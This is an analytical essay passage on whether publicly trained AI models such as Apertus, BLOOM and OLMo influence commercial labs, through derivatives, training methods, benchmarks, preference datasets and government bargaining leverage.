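Ticino's migration office, the canton's main beneficiary, uses Apertus to translate personal documents. The office chose the model for the languages it supports and because the documents never leave the canton's machines. This is a success for a public model, but translating a residence permit doesn't require the model to take a position on immigration, and a city chatbot that explains recycling dates would rarely need to take one either. The number of people who get answers to contested questions from Apertus must therefore be much smaller than the number who use it.

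Apertus also reaches people through other developers. Lavrovsky counts more than a hundred derivatives, while 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports more than 170,000 for Qwen. One Apertus derivative is a version of SEA-LION. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus because it is "one of the few truly open-source models", which matters when researchers need to know what went into the training. He was praising the project's transparency, which its makers advertise as a Swiss value, but he did not say that he wanted a Swiss outlook. A team that starts from the base version of Apertus also doesn't get the Charter, which is introduced only in post-training.

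The companies GoTo and Indosat built Indonesia's Sahabat-AI from versions of SEA-LION that were based on models from Google and Meta. Users of Sahabat-AI may benefit from the regional text Singapore used to train SEA-LION, but any leaning the model inherited could come from Google, Meta or SEA-LION's developer.

The audience for Apertus may grow. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, the Swiss company behind the assistant Lumo, will pass on feedback that its users volunteer to the Apertus researchers. This feedback should help make the model more useful, but the researchers will probably learn less from it about users' values, since people mostly rate answers by helpfulness.

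### Methods, data and people

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method whose formula appeared earlier, is the clearest case of a large company using a university idea to train its model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in 2023. It needs no separate reward model, so it is simpler and takes less compute than the method it replaced. Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3, so the method has shaped far more conversations than any publicly trained model.

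Public compute had little to do with DPO's development. Stanford is a private university, its own AI centre supplied part of the computing, and none of the models in the experiments had more than about 6 billion parameters. DPO also doesn't specify which values a model should learn, and Meta used the method with its own preferences.

BigScience, the collaboration that later built BLOOM, is a better example of work done on a public machine contributing to a commercial lab's model. In 2021 it published T0, a model trained on a wide range of tasks rewritten as plain instructions. Google then included 193 of those tasks among the 1,836 it used to train Flan-PaLM, one of its early instruction-following models. BigScience had processed the data and run its evaluations on Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer, but trained T0 on chips that Google donated. The tasks included summarizing an article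 and judging whether a film review was positive, so they taught Flan-PaLM to follow instructions rather than to take a French or international view.

Three people who had worked on BigScience's BLOOM model, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, later joined Mistral and were among the 18 who wrote the paper on its first model. By Lambert and Brand's count, Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Training BLOOM presumably made these engineers better at their work at Mistral, which is what governments hope for when they pay for skills, but there is no sign that they brought BigScience's ethical charter there.

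An academic filter can pass one commercial lab's style into another's training data. DCLM, a 2024 project by universities and companies including Apple, trained a small program to recognize good web pages. Its examples of good text included OpenHermes, the collection of mostly GPT-4 replies that EuroLLM's developers also used, so the program favored pages that read a bit like GPT-4. NVIDIA then used the program to help choose the text for Nemotron-CC, a large pretraining dataset.

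Newer public projects have produced research and data that the large labs could use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list about two dozen papers connected with Apertus, including ones on respecting websites' opt-outs and on a post-training method called QRPO. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reports that it helped build MixtureVitae, the first permissively licensed dataset to match leading datasets that are less strict about rights, and one that is particularly strong on mathematics and code. A company might well adopt MixtureVitae to avoid copyright lawsuits, but none of the large labs appears to have said that it trains on MixtureVitae or with QRPO.

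Apertus has borrowed from companies too. Its pretraining code extends NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and its optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, came from a project between EPFL and Apple. Techniques used in a public model are therefore not always public inventions.

### Tests and preference data

Labs regularly report their scores on academic tests. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 includes INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages that members of the Apertus team helped write. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on BBQ, a New York University test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. Neither test took much computing to make. Because both have right answers, they push every developer towards the same target.

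The labs mostly use their own tests for questions without right answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for measuring political bias in autumn 2025, and Anthropic also created GlobalOpinionQA. The public contribution to GlobalOpinionQA was the World Values Survey, which researchers compiled from decades of interviews without using AI chips.

PRISM is the academic dataset that comes closest to recording the world's values in a form labs could train on. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, had 1,500 people in 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the replies. Microsoft donated computing and Meta was among the funders. Researchers cite PRISM widely, but no large lab seems to have said that it used the data to train its main assistant. PRISM is small for that purpose, with about 8,000 conversations, whereas the ordinary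 reward model used for Apertus was trained on 26 million comparisons. Researchers at Meta later collected nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, which suggests that the idea of gathering preferences across countries has spread.

In a few cases, outsiders' values did get into a commercial model. About 1,000 Americans produced 75 principles in an exercise Anthropic ran, and when it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it had added one of them, on disability rights. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to judge its models' answers and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Both companies ran these exercises themselves, without public compute, and decided what to keep.

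### Does a domestic model give a government leverage?

A publicly trained model could also have an influence without anyone copying it, if it lets a government refuse a bad offer. Suppose a commercial model is worth V to a government and costs the supplier c to provide, and the government's best alternative is worth d after costs. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, then

price = c + ½ (V − d − c).

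If V is $10 million and c is $2 million, a government with no alternative pays $6 million. An alternative worth $4 million lowers the price to $4 million. The government could also ask for something other than money, such as different answers on a sensitive subject.

But d is the value of the best alternative. If an adapted Gemma would be worth $4 million and the public model $3 million, the public model adds nothing to the government's negotiating position. This is probably the usual case, given how far Apertus trails Gemma 4 on most tests. The exceptions are tasks at which the public model is better, such as Ticino's translations. If companies stopped publishing good open weights, a public model would also be worth much more in a negotiation, provided that someone had kept it up to date.

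Governments have certainly got companies to change their products, by other means:

- **Italy, 2023.** The data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, then restored it a month later with an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Minerva, the Italian public model, came out the following year.
- **India, 2024.** Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem. It soon restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India. No Indian model of the time could have replaced Gemini.
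- **United Arab Emirates, 2025.** OpenAI began offering governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, along with help building data centres. The Emirates were the first partner and already had the Falcon models, so this is the likeliest case of a domestic model helping. But they could also pay for a vast data centre, and OpenAI's offer was open to countries with no model at all.

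President Trump's order on ideological neutrality worked through the government's purchasing power. None of these cases shows that a publicly trained model changed a commercial model's output. Negotiations are private, so an official may have mentioned a domestic alternative without anyone reporting it, but the public record points to the influence of laws and market size.

### Do values travel with the methods?

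Supporters of academic AI can fairly say that market share is the wrong test of influence. An academic method used in Llama 3 reaches more people than Apertus ever will, and a university can publish a finding that companies then have to answer. In computer vision, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A follow-up the next year found that all three had cut those errors considerably.

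The companies agreed that these were errors, though. A study showing that an assistant is more secular than most Nigerians gives its developer no such obvious reason to act, since the developer may reply that the model treats people equally and should continue to. So far, labs have readily adopted academic work that makes training cheaper or corrects an acknowledged fault, but they have kept control of contested decisions.

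Fully open models are most useful for letting outsiders examine how a model's views relate to its training data. Ceron and colleagues could compare OLMo's political stances with its training text only because the Allen Institute had published the text. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Llama. Jaggi told ti&m that more than 100 scientific publications already draw on Apertus. He also said commercial providers shouldn't decide alone how AI reflects human values, and that he hoped Apertus would help start a public discussion of the question.

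Most researchers still work with commercial models. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model*, an unsigned count of model names in preprints, found Qwen in 1.30 percent of papers in the third quarter of 2026, OLMo in 0.18 percent and BLOOM in less than 0.1 percent. A mention doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and one study of where a model's opinions come from may be worth many that use Qwen as a convenient tool. Publicly trained models have a realistic chance of influencing the large labs through research on where opinions come from, more than through their own users.
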